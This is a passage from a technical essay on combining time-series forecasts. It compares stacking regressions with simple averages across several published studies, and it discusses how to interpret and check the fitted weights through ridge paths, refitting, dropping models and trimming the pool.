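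The regression was RidgeCV, the default meta-learner in scikit-learn's stacking tool. It sets the strength of its ridge penalty by cross-validation. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

| Teams | Days per weight | RMSSE, simple average | RMSSE, stacking regression | Ratio of the two | Ratio from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.348 | 0.430 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.353 | 0.560 | 1.59 | 1.41 |
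| 15 | 1.4 | 0.351 | 0.935 | 2.66 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.354 | 2.314 | 6.54 | no upper limit |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.368 | 0.788 | 2.14 | does not apply |

The last column is the square root of (T − 1)/(T − p − 1) with T = 21. It compares least squares with the best weights, whereas the column before it compares ridge with the simple average, so the two should agree only roughly. In both, the error grows slowly at first and then rises sharply as the number of weights approaches the number of days. With 20 teams and scikit-learn's default intercept, the regression has 21 coefficients for 21 days, enough to fit the past almost exactly, including its noise. With 50 teams, many sets of weights fit the past exactly, and ridge picks a set with small weights, so the error falls again.

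The penalty was evidently much too weak. By default, RidgeCV tries only three values of alpha (0.1, 1 and 10). With 21 rows, an alpha of 10 equals λ = 0.48 in the stacking objective. A penalty of that size affects the weights only if the forecasts differ by about one unit of sales, and forecasts of a whole store's sales probably differ by far more. Su and colleagues blame the unconstrained weights and the shortage of observations. They did not test a ridge or lasso regression with non-negative weights, so the experiment does not show how much the constraint would have helped.

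Methods with fewer quantities to estimate did much better on the same data. Weights based only on each team's past error variance beat the simple average for every number of teams, by 0.2% to 1.7%. Adding a single correlation, shared by all pairs of teams, gave an error 4.2% below the simple average's with 50 teams but 0.8% above it with five. Both results agree with Smith and Wallis's advice. Su and colleagues' proposed method, which also uses how far each current forecast is from the others, had an error 2.3% to 6.2% below the simple average's.

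The choice of teams probably helped the simple average. The organisers ranked teams by accuracy over the same 28 days, including the seven test days, so the pool contained only teams that had forecast well. A forecaster choosing teams in advance would have included some poor ones, and equal weights would have lost more accuracy.

A second test used the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of economists, and the regression's weights were based on only the latest 16 quarters. From 2000 to mid-2025, averaged over forecasts for the current and next quarters, the regression's RMSSE was higher than the simple average's by 72% for growth, 67% for the change in unemployment and 43% for inflation. The regression did beat every other method for next quarter's change in unemployment, at 2.52 against 2.71 for the simple average. But this one good result means little, because the few quarters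 with the largest jumps, such as spring 2020, have a large effect on squared errors. Weights based on error variances did worse than the simple average for growth and inflation in this test, perhaps because the economists in the survey change from quarter to quarter.

### Errors measured on the fitting data

Li and Ruan report far better results for their non-negative lasso and ridge, both with λ = 1, on monthly tourist numbers.

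| Method | RMSE | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each measure | 88,134 | 0.1465 | 0.9523 |
| Simple average | 84,187 | 0.1609 | 0.9468 |
| Weights based on each model's past MAPE | 85,293 | 0.1816 | 1.1029 |
| Stacking, ridge | 80,361 | 0.1051 | 0.5922 |
| Stacking, lasso | 79,550 | 0.0961 | 0.5421 |

The lasso's MAPE is 40% lower than the simple average's. But these errors come from the same 24 months that Li and Ruan used to fit the weights, so the lasso's error measures how well its weights fit past data, whereas the simple average had no weights to fit.

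The size of the resulting bias depends on how they set up the regression. With 13 free weights for each destination, least squares on 24 independent months would give an in-sample RMSE 32% below that of the best possible weights and an RMSE on new data about 52% above it. With one regression for all 480 rows, the in-sample RMSE would be only about 1% too low.

The reported errors suggest that the weights did not come from a single regression on raw visitor counts. The lasso's RMSE is only 5.5% below the simple average's, while its MAPE, which counts all destinations equally, is 40% lower. A single regression on raw counts would minimise squared error, which Hong Kong and Macao dominate, so it should mainly have reduced the RMSE. Separate regressions for each destination could produce the reported pattern, and so could a regression on logarithms or scaled data. A fairer test would fit the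 weights on 2018 data and measure the errors in 2019.

Li and Ruan also won the point-forecast track of a tourism forecasting competition held in 2023, but their entry depended on much more than stacking. The competition asked for monthly arrivals from August 2023 to July 2024, while Chinese travel was still recovering from the pandemic. They built the forecasts in three steps:

1. They combined their models' forecasts to estimate how many tourists would have travelled without the pandemic, and multiplied the July 2024 figure by a recovery coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0. The coefficient came from scores for travel policy, distance and recovery so far.
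2. They estimated arrivals for June 2023 from web searches and flight numbers.
3. They joined the two points with three different curves, averaged the curves and added a seasonal pattern.

The paper does not say whether the simple average, the error-based weights, the lasso or ridge produced the first-step forecasts, and it does not test the entry with a different combination. The recovery coefficient, which lowers the forecast by up to 40%, probably mattered more than that choice. For Chinese Taipei, for example, a coefficient of 0.6 was much too high, and the entry had a MASE of 7.8, compared with 0.35 for a naive forecast that assumed no recovery.

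The entry's average MASE was 2.15, compared with 2.42 for the best benchmark, a seasonal ARIMA model. The benchmarks used no search data, flight data or judgement about the recovery, so the lower error is evidence for the whole procedure but doesn't show whether stacking contributed to it.

### Weekly series

Godahewa and colleagues tested their pooled non-negative lasso on data they had not used to fit it. The table gives its mean sMAPE, in percent, on six datasets. sMAPE divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

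| Dataset | Series | Weeks ahead | Simple average | One pooled lasso | One lasso per horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 weekly | 359 | 13 | 6.84 | 6.42 | 6.93 |
| Cash withdrawals | 111 | 8 | 10.38 | 10.16 | 12.04 |
| Wikipedia page views | 1,000 | 8 | 29.58 | 26.73 | 26.82 |
| Household energy (Ausgrid) | 299 | 8 | 22.66 | 24.45 | 25.85 |
| Road traffic | 862 | 8 | 11.67 | 11.76 | 11.26 |
| Solar power | 137 | 5 | 22.81 | 19.02 | 20.57 |

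The pooled lasso beat the simple average on four datasets, but lost by 8% on household energy and by less than 1% on road traffic. The winner on each dataset is the same by mean MASE. On the M4 data, the lasso's score of 6.42 would have beaten the best original competition entry, which scored 6.58.

The largest gains came where some base models were poor. The solar series have at most 44 weeks of history, less than one yearly cycle. The neural network had an error of 27.78 on them, but the simple average still included its forecasts. On the Wikipedia data, the lasso beat the simple average by 10% but improved on the neural network's error of 26.86 by only 0.5%, so stacking was useful there mainly because it limited the influence of the weaker models.

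The loss on household energy may be due to errors that were correlated across households rather than to a shortage of rows. The pooled regression had 2,392 rows for four weights, so by the formula it should beat the simple average if the average's error variance is more than about 0.2% above that of the best weights. But the 299 households are all in Australia, and their validation windows probably cover the same eight weeks, so weather that suited one model would have suited it in most of the rows. In the extreme case, where all households' errors move together, there are only eight independent observations and the threshold rises to 133%. The weights were also fitted on one part of the year and tested on the next.

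The comparison with separate regressions for each horizon supports the same conclusion. If the series run over the same dates, all the outcomes for one horizon come from a single week. Splitting the regression by horizon raised the error by 19% for the cash withdrawal data, which has the fewest series, and by 6% to 8% for solar power, household energy and the M4 data. On the two largest datasets, it made little difference for Wikipedia and lowered the error by 4% for road traffic. These datasets have 862 or 1,000 series, which seems to be enough to fit each horizon separately, and road traffic forecasts may benefit from weights that change with the horizon.

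More flexible ways of combining the same four models generally did worse. Godahewa and colleagues adapted the method that came second in the M4 competition. It uses boosted decision trees to choose weights from 42 features of each series, such as trend and seasonality. Their version had a higher mean sMAPE than the simple average on all six datasets. Adding the 42 features to the pooled lasso raised its error on every dataset except solar power.

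Across all 2,768 series, the pooled lasso was significantly better than the simple average, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. However, the test treats each series as separate evidence, and series from the same weeks are not independent. Two thirds of the series also come from the Wikipedia and road traffic data, and each series has only one test period. The study is better read as six results, four for stacking and two against.

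### Death rates in 44 populations

Kessy, Sherris and colleagues (2020), in *Stacked Regression Ensemble Learning for Mortality Forecasting*, combined six statistical models of death rates for men and women in 22 countries. They forecast the logarithm of the death rate at each age, one to 15 years ahead, with a separate set of weights for each horizon. Each set summed to one. They compared several meta-learners, including non-negative least squares, ridge, lasso and the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties.

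Stacking improved accuracy over the individual models by 13% to 49% for men and 20% to 90% for women. These ranges are weak evidence for the value of fitted weights, because a simple average also beats most of the models it averages. Kessy and colleagues conclude that stacking also beat the other combinations, including the simple average, but they don't say by how much.

At short horizons, fitted weights probably improved little on the simple average. For men in England and Wales, the elastic net gave all six models nearly equal weights, between 0.14 and 0.18, for forecasts one year ahead. For forecasts 15 years ahead, one model had a weight of 0.48 and another dropped out, so fitted weights had more room to help. However, the data may hold less information than the number of rows suggests. One regression has 1,199 rows for its six weights, but they cover only about 30 years, with some 40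 ages in each, and a harsh winter raises death rates at most ages at once. If the errors at all ages moved together, the formula implies that fitted weights would do better only if the simple average's error variance were more than about 21% above that of the best weights.

The study does not consistently support the penalty. Among the combinations, the elastic net ranked highest for men, but non-negative least squares, which has no penalty, ranked highest for women.

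### Fifty datasets

Larger experiments since 2020 have mostly favoured fitted weights. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets with about 90,000 series in total. The datasets include weekly versions of the M4, cash withdrawal and road traffic data. The base models include exponential smoothing, five neural networks and two boosted-tree models. All the fitted combinations use five validation windows.

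The linear stackers have non-negative weights, which in some of them must also sum to one. The weights minimise the error measure used in the test instead of the squared error, with no lasso or ridge penalty. The experiment therefore tests the constraints with a great deal of data, but not the penalties.

The table gives errors relative to the median of the base forecasts, averaged over the datasets. Point forecasts are single numbers, scored by MASE. Probabilistic forecasts give nine quantiles of the outcome.

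| Method | Point forecasts | Probabilistic forecasts | Probabilistic, six base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single best model in validation | 1.026 | 1.001 | 1.058 |
| Weights based on each model's past error | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.994 |
| Greedy selection | 0.975 | 0.952 | 0.990 |
| Linear stacker | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.978 |
| Nonlinear stacker | 1.033 | 1.011 | 1.002 |
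| Multi-layer stacking | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

Greedy selection adds one model at a time to an average and allows repeats, so its weights are also non-negative and sum to one. Multi-layer stacking uses another round of greedy selection to combine 14 different combinations. The last column shows the results without the five strongest base models.

The linear stacker's error was 2.5% lower than the median's for point forecasts and 5.3% lower for probabilistic ones. For point forecasts, it was the best of these methods, along with one that selects a single stacker, on only three datasets, while the median was the best on seven. But the linear stacker had a better average rank, 3.8 compared with the median's 5.5. The median is a reasonable stand-in for the simple average because its average rank was better.

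The comparison slightly favours the linear stackers. Each row shows the method in a family with the best average rank on the test data. There were 18 linear stackers to choose from but only two simple averages, so the linear family had more chances to do well by luck. The 2.5% gap could have been somewhat smaller if the methods had been chosen before the test.

*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles* presents these results as evidence against the forecast combination puzzle, which it traces to small datasets, statistical models and point forecasts. The formula suggests that dataset size explains much of the puzzle. Even the smallest dataset, on electricity demand, has 960 rows for fitting 11 weights, if each model gets one weight for the whole dataset. If the rows were independent, the simple average's error variance would need to be only about 1% above that of the best weights for fitted weights to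 beat it. The corresponding figure for Clemen and Winkler's forecasters was 27%.

The best linear stacker for point forecasts had the fewest weights. It used a single non-negative weight per model for all series and horizons, and the weights summed to one. Other versions gave each series its own weights. For a weekly dataset with an eight-week horizon, those versions have 40 rows per series to fit the same 11 weights, which raises the threshold back to 34%.

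## What the fitted weights say about the base models

A weight is the amount by which the combined forecast rises when one base forecast rises by one unit and the others stay the same. It reflects what a model adds to the rest of the pool, over one validation window and under one penalty. It is not a grade, although forecasters often read a large weight as the sign of a good model and zero as the sign of a bad one. Zou and colleagues note that weights between zero and one look more like probabilities, but a weight of 0.78 on A does not mean a 78% chance that A is the best model. In the running example, A is certainly the most accurate model, and its best weight is still 0.78.

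### Why a useful model can get zero

B gets no weight, although it is as accurate as C, because its errors overlap with A's. If A's forecasts stopped arriving, adding B to C would lower the error variance from 9 to 5.50, with a weight of 0.50 on each.

The table shows how much B's weight depends on the setting, although B's own forecasts never change.

| Pool and penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
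| A, B and C, no penalty | 0.78 | 0 | 0.22 |
| A, B and C, ridge with λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| B and C only, no penalty | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Models built on the same history usually have correlated errors. If the three models' errors were uncorrelated, the best weights would be inversely proportional to the error variances, which gives 0.53 on A and 0.24 on each of the others. The weights would then rank the models by accuracy.

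### Near-duplicate models

Suppose the forecaster adds a fourth model that is almost a copy of A. Its error variance is also 4, and its errors have a correlation of 0.99 with A's and the same covariances as A's with the errors of B and C. The best weights are now 0.39 on A, 0.39 on the copy and 0.22 on C. A's weight has halved, although A is as accurate as before.

Past data can hardly determine this split. The difference between the two forecasts has a variance of only 0.08, so with 20 past periods the standard error of the split is √(3.54/(20 × 0.08)), or about 1.5. In roughly four out of five samples, non-negative least squares would therefore give one of the two models a weight of zero, and which one is a matter of chance. An analyst could then report that the regression had dropped A, even though A was the most accurate model in the original pool. The combined forecast would be almost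 as accurate, because its error variance is 3.56 with all of that weight on one model and 3.54 with an even split.

As with identical forecasts, a ridge penalty determines how the weight is split between the two models, but a lasso penalty does not. At λ = 1, ridge reduces the standard error of the split from 1.5 to about 0.06, so both models get weights close to 0.38.

Ridge, however, gives a model a larger total share when it appears twice. At λ = 10, A has 41% of the total weight without a copy, and A and its copy together have 57%. With a very strong penalty every model gets the same weight, so each extra version of a model raises its family's share of the total. The 90 risk models that Taylor and Wang combine include 54 versions of GARCH, a standard model of how the size of price movements changes over time. Many differ only in the assumed distribution or in the last step of the calculation.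 Equal weights would give the GARCH family 60% of the total. The weight on any single version would mean little, but the sum over the family could still be informative.

### The weights in the weekly-data study

Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2020) publish the weights of their pooled lasso in *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting*, a later version of the weekly-data study. They add a seventh dataset, the weekly sales of 28 product categories at a Chicago-area grocery chain. Of the three statistical base models, TBATS and DHR-ARIMA describe the yearly season with sine and cosine waves, while Theta extends the recent level and trend and ignores the season.

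The table gives each model's weight, with the model's own mean MASE on the test weeks in parentheses. A lower MASE is better.

| Dataset | TBATS | DHR-ARIMA | Theta | Neural network | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 weekly | 0.712 (2.249) | 0.009 (2.418) | 0.044 (2.734) | 0.238 (2.482) | 1.003 |
| Cash withdrawals | 0.408 (0.864) | 0.042 (0.854) | 0.049 (0.898) | 0.477 (0.768) | 0.976 |
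| Wikipedia page views | 0.006 (0.692) | 0 (0.834) | 0 (0.688) | 0.976 (0.608) | 0.982 |
| Household energy | 0.219 (1.045) | 0 (1.068) | 0 (1.206) | 0.642 (1.042) | 0.861 |
| Road traffic | 0.226 (1.149) | 0.110 (1.023) | 0 (1.122) | 0.633 (1.128) | 0.969 |
| Solar power | 0.042 (0.910) | 0.003 (0.991) | 0.950 (1.224) | 0 (1.422) | 0.995 |
| Grocery sales | 0 (0.936) | 0 (0.926) | 0.321 (0.877) | 0.676 (0.811) | 0.997 |

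Godahewa and colleagues conclude that the method can identify the best models to combine, citing the M4, cash withdrawal, Wikipedia and grocery data, where the largest weight went to the best base model. On the household energy data, the largest weight also went to the base model with the best mean MASE, though the difference was small (1.042 against 1.045).

The smaller weights follow accuracy less closely. On the cash withdrawal data, DHR-ARIMA was slightly more accurate than TBATS but got a tenth of its weight. Both models use sine and cosine waves, so their errors may be similar, in which case one of them would be enough. On the road traffic data, Theta got no weight, while TBATS got 0.226 despite being less accurate on both mean MASE and mean sMAPE. The models with zero weight were not always the worst, even though the lasso was chosen to drop bad models.

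On the solar power data, Theta got 95% of the weight and TBATS got 4%, although Theta was less accurate, with a MASE about a third higher.

### The solar power weights

On the solar data, the stack was more accurate than Theta, with a mean sMAPE of 19.02 against 24.76 and a mean MASE of 0.905 against 1.224. This is a second puzzle, because a stack that is almost entirely Theta should be about as accurate as Theta.

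A change in conditions between the validation and test weeks could explain the first puzzle, since Theta may have been the best model in the five validation weeks and then done badly in the five test weeks. But this cannot explain the second puzzle, because a stack made up mostly of Theta's forecasts would also have done badly in the test weeks.

The logarithm does not explain it either. If two forecasts differ by x on the logarithmic scale, their sMAPE can differ by at most 100x percentage points. The stack beat Theta by 5.74 points, so its forecasts must have differed from Theta's by at least 6% on average. Judging by the models' own errors, neither TBATS nor DHR-ARIMA can have differed from Theta by much more than 0.45 on the logarithmic scale on average. With weights of 0.042 and 0.003, together they could have moved the stack's forecasts by only about 2%.

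The rest must have come from a shift in the overall level of the forecasts. Without an intercept, only the total weight of 0.995 could have caused it. On a logarithmic scale, that total lowers a forecast of 1,000 by 3.4% and one of 100,000 by 5.6%. This could be enough if the solar figures are large, but an intercept would produce such a shift in any units.

Neither version of the paper mentions an intercept. Godahewa and colleagues used glmnet, which includes one by default.

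The household energy data give stronger evidence that the stacking regression included an intercept. The weights there sum to 0.861. Without an intercept, if every model forecast 100, the combined forecast would be 100 to the power 0.861, which is 53. If the outcome were 100, the sMAPE would be 62%, but the stack's mean sMAPE was 24.45%, much like that of its best base models. If the figures are weekly kilowatt-hours, many households would use about 100, so the published weights only make sense with an intercept. The code is public, so rerunning it and printing the intercept would show whether this is right.

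With an intercept, the regression corrects the models' average errors, so the weights depend on the errors that remain. Suppose model E's forecasts are 3 too high on average, with an error variance of 1, while model A's are unbiased, with an error variance of 4. Their errors are independent. E alone has a mean squared error of 10, and A has 4. If the weights sum to one, a regression with an intercept gives E a weight of 0.8 and A a weight of 0.2, and subtracts 2.4, which reduces the mean squared error to 0.8. E gets most of the weight despite its larger mean squared error because the intercept can correct its bias.

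Something similar probably happened with Theta. All 137 solar plants are in Alabama, so a cloudy spell or the seasonal decline in sunlight affects them together. A model with no seasonal component would then forecast too high or too low for nearly all the plants, and an intercept can remove that shared error. Theta may have been the best model at capturing the remaining differences between plants. The correction would have helped in the test weeks only if Theta erred in the same direction again. The lasso penalty had little to do with the result, since an ordinary regression on the same four forecasts had almost the same sMAPE, 19.18.

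### What a total below one means on a logarithmic scale

With an intercept, a total weight below one narrows the gaps between the forecasts for different series. Suppose that the intercept for the household data leaves a forecast of 100 unchanged. If the base models all give the same forecast for another household, a total weight of 0.861 would put the combined forecast 13.9% closer to 100.

| Forecast by every model | Combined forecast |
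|---|---|
| 50 | 55 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 726 |

Small users' forecasts go up and large users' forecasts go down, even when all the models agree. This is right on average if unusually high forecasts are partly due to error. The best total weight is M/(M + V), where M is now the variance of the logarithm of the outcomes. A total of 0.861 requires M to be about six times V. For example, the models could typically be off by 30% while household use typically differs from the middle by a factor of two, and both figures are plausible.

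Without an intercept, M would be the mean square of the logarithms, about 21 for values near 100. A best total of 0.861 would then mean that the models are typically off by a factor of six, which they were not.

The narrowing may be one reason the stack did worse than the simple average on this dataset. A household that always uses a lot of electricity gets a lower forecast every week, whether or not its past forecasts have been too high.

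### Reading shares, total and intercept separately

For household energy, the weights are 0.219 for TBATS and 0.642 for the neural network. Dividing each by their sum, 0.861, gives shares of 25% and 75%. Reporting only the raw weights mixes the split between the models with the level correction, and readers cannot reproduce the forecasts without the intercept.

### Refitting on other periods

The simplest check on a weight is to fit it again on different data. In the running example, B would get a positive weight in about a fifth of 20-period windows, although its best non-negative weight is zero, and C would get no weight in about 6% of them. A forecaster with several validation windows can fit the weights on each one and report the range for each weight, which is more informative than a single estimate to three decimals.

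A forecaster with one long window can check how stable the weights are by cutting the window into blocks of consecutive periods, drawing blocks at random with replacement, and refitting the weights on each new sample. Resampling single rows would make the weights look more stable than they are, because errors in neighbouring periods are similar. If many series cover the same dates, each block should contain all the series for its dates.

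Because the weekly-data study has a single validation window, resampling its 299 households would show how much the weights depend on the choice of households, but not how they would differ in another season. Dependence on the season is the greater risk when weather affects every household.

### Following the weights as λ changes

A ridge path, the set of weights at each value of λ, shows which parts of the split the data determine well. A share that changes sharply under a tiny penalty has little support in the data. With the near-copy of A in the pool, raising λ from 0 to 1 takes the split between A and the copy from almost arbitrary to almost even, while C's best share rises only from 0.22 to 0.24.

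Only the start of the ridge path, where the penalty is weak, is informative, because a strong ridge penalty makes all the weights nearly equal. A lasso path is of little use for this check because it mainly shows the sum of the weights shrinking.

### Dropping one model at a time

The forecaster can measure a model's contribution by removing it, refitting the weights on the others, and comparing the errors on later periods. In the running example, removing A raises the error variance from 3.56 to 5.50, removing C raises it to 4.00, and removing B changes nothing.

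Near-duplicates distort this test as well. If the pool includes the copy, removing A raises the error variance by only 0.01, because the copy replaces it. Removing both raises the variance by almost 2, so the test should remove similar models together.

Godahewa and colleagues ran a different version of the test. For each series, they chose the model with the lowest error on the test weeks, then repeated this with each model left out in turn. The table gives the weights and the rise in mean sMAPE, in percentage points, when each model is left out.

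| Dataset | | TBATS | DHR-ARIMA | Theta | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Weight | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.950 | 0 |
| | Rise without it | 1.76 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Household energy | Weight | 0.219 | 0 | 0 | 0.642 |
| | Rise without it | 0.70 | 1.75 | 0.55 | 1.79 |
| Road traffic | Weight | 0.226 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.633 |
| | Rise without it | 0.10 | 1.56 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

On the household data, removing DHR-ARIMA reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the neural network, even though DHR-ARIMA had zero weight. On the solar data, removing Theta made little difference.

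The two measures differ because a pooled weight applies to every series, while the hindsight test favours a model that is best for some series, however bad it is for the others. In the road traffic data, for example, DHR-ARIMA had the lowest median sMAPE of the four models (8.39) but the highest mean (13.58). It forecast most series well and a few very badly, and squared errors give those few a lot of weight. The hindsight test also overstates the value of every model, because adding a model can never raise an error that the forecaster minimises in hindsight.

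A large rise next to a small weight is a sign that one set of weights may not suit all the series. The forecaster could then try separate weights for groups of series, if each group has enough rows.

### Settling the pool first

Many of these difficulties come from putting too many similar models into the regression. Forecast trimming removes some of these models before any weights are fitted. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (Wang, Kang and Li, 2022) reviews the earlier trimming rules, most of which are based only on accuracy. One keeps about five of the best models. Another ranks the models and cuts the list where accuracy falls sharply.

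Accuracy alone cannot separate B from C. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure how different two forecasts are, using the average squared difference between them over the forecast horizon. This needs no outcomes. In the running example, its expected value is 0.08 for A and the copy, 3.4 for A and B, 9 for A and C, and 14 for B and C. The measure also gives the disagreement term that, as described earlier, lowers a combination's error. For a simple average of K forecasts:

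error variance of the average = mean of the error variances − (sum of the squared differences over all pairs) / K²

For A and B this gives 6.5 − 3.4/4 = 5.65, and for A and C it gives 6.5 − 9/4 = 4.25. C combines better with A than B does because C is as accurate as B and its forecasts differ more from A's.

The same measure shows how precisely the data can determine the split between two models. The standard error of the split is about √(V/(T × d)), where d is the average squared difference. For A and C with 20 periods, the standard error is 0.14. For A and the copy, reaching 0.1 would take about 4,400 independent periods. A forecaster can group or merge pairs like A and the copy before the fit and give the group one weight.

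Some earlier methods remove inaccurate models first and then models with highly correlated errors. Wang and colleagues object that a weak model may still help if it is different enough from the others. They first remove models whose accuracy varies too much, since these are more likely to give a very bad forecast, and then judge the rest on accuracy and diversity together. Their method generally forecast better than the alternatives they tested, but they also found that trimming does not always have to take diversity into account.

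Trimming also helped in two of the studies described earlier. Taylor and Wang got more accurate forecasts from six methods, chosen to be different, than from all 90. Godahewa and colleagues also fitted their lasso to a larger pool, the four models in the table plus five others. The larger pool had a higher mean sMAPE on five of the seven datasets, the same on one, and a lower one only for household energy. On the solar data the error rose from 19.02 to 22.48. If the lasso were good at dropping unhelpful models, the five extra ones should have done no harm. Godahewa and colleagues chose the smaller pool partly because of its results on these same test weeks, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

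Trimming the pool by past accuracy is part of the fitting. If a forecaster uses the same window to choose the models and fit their weights, the surviving models look better, and their weights more certain, than they are. Choosing the models on earlier windows avoids this. Repeating the choice at each refit in the refitting check also avoids it, and shows how often each model survives.
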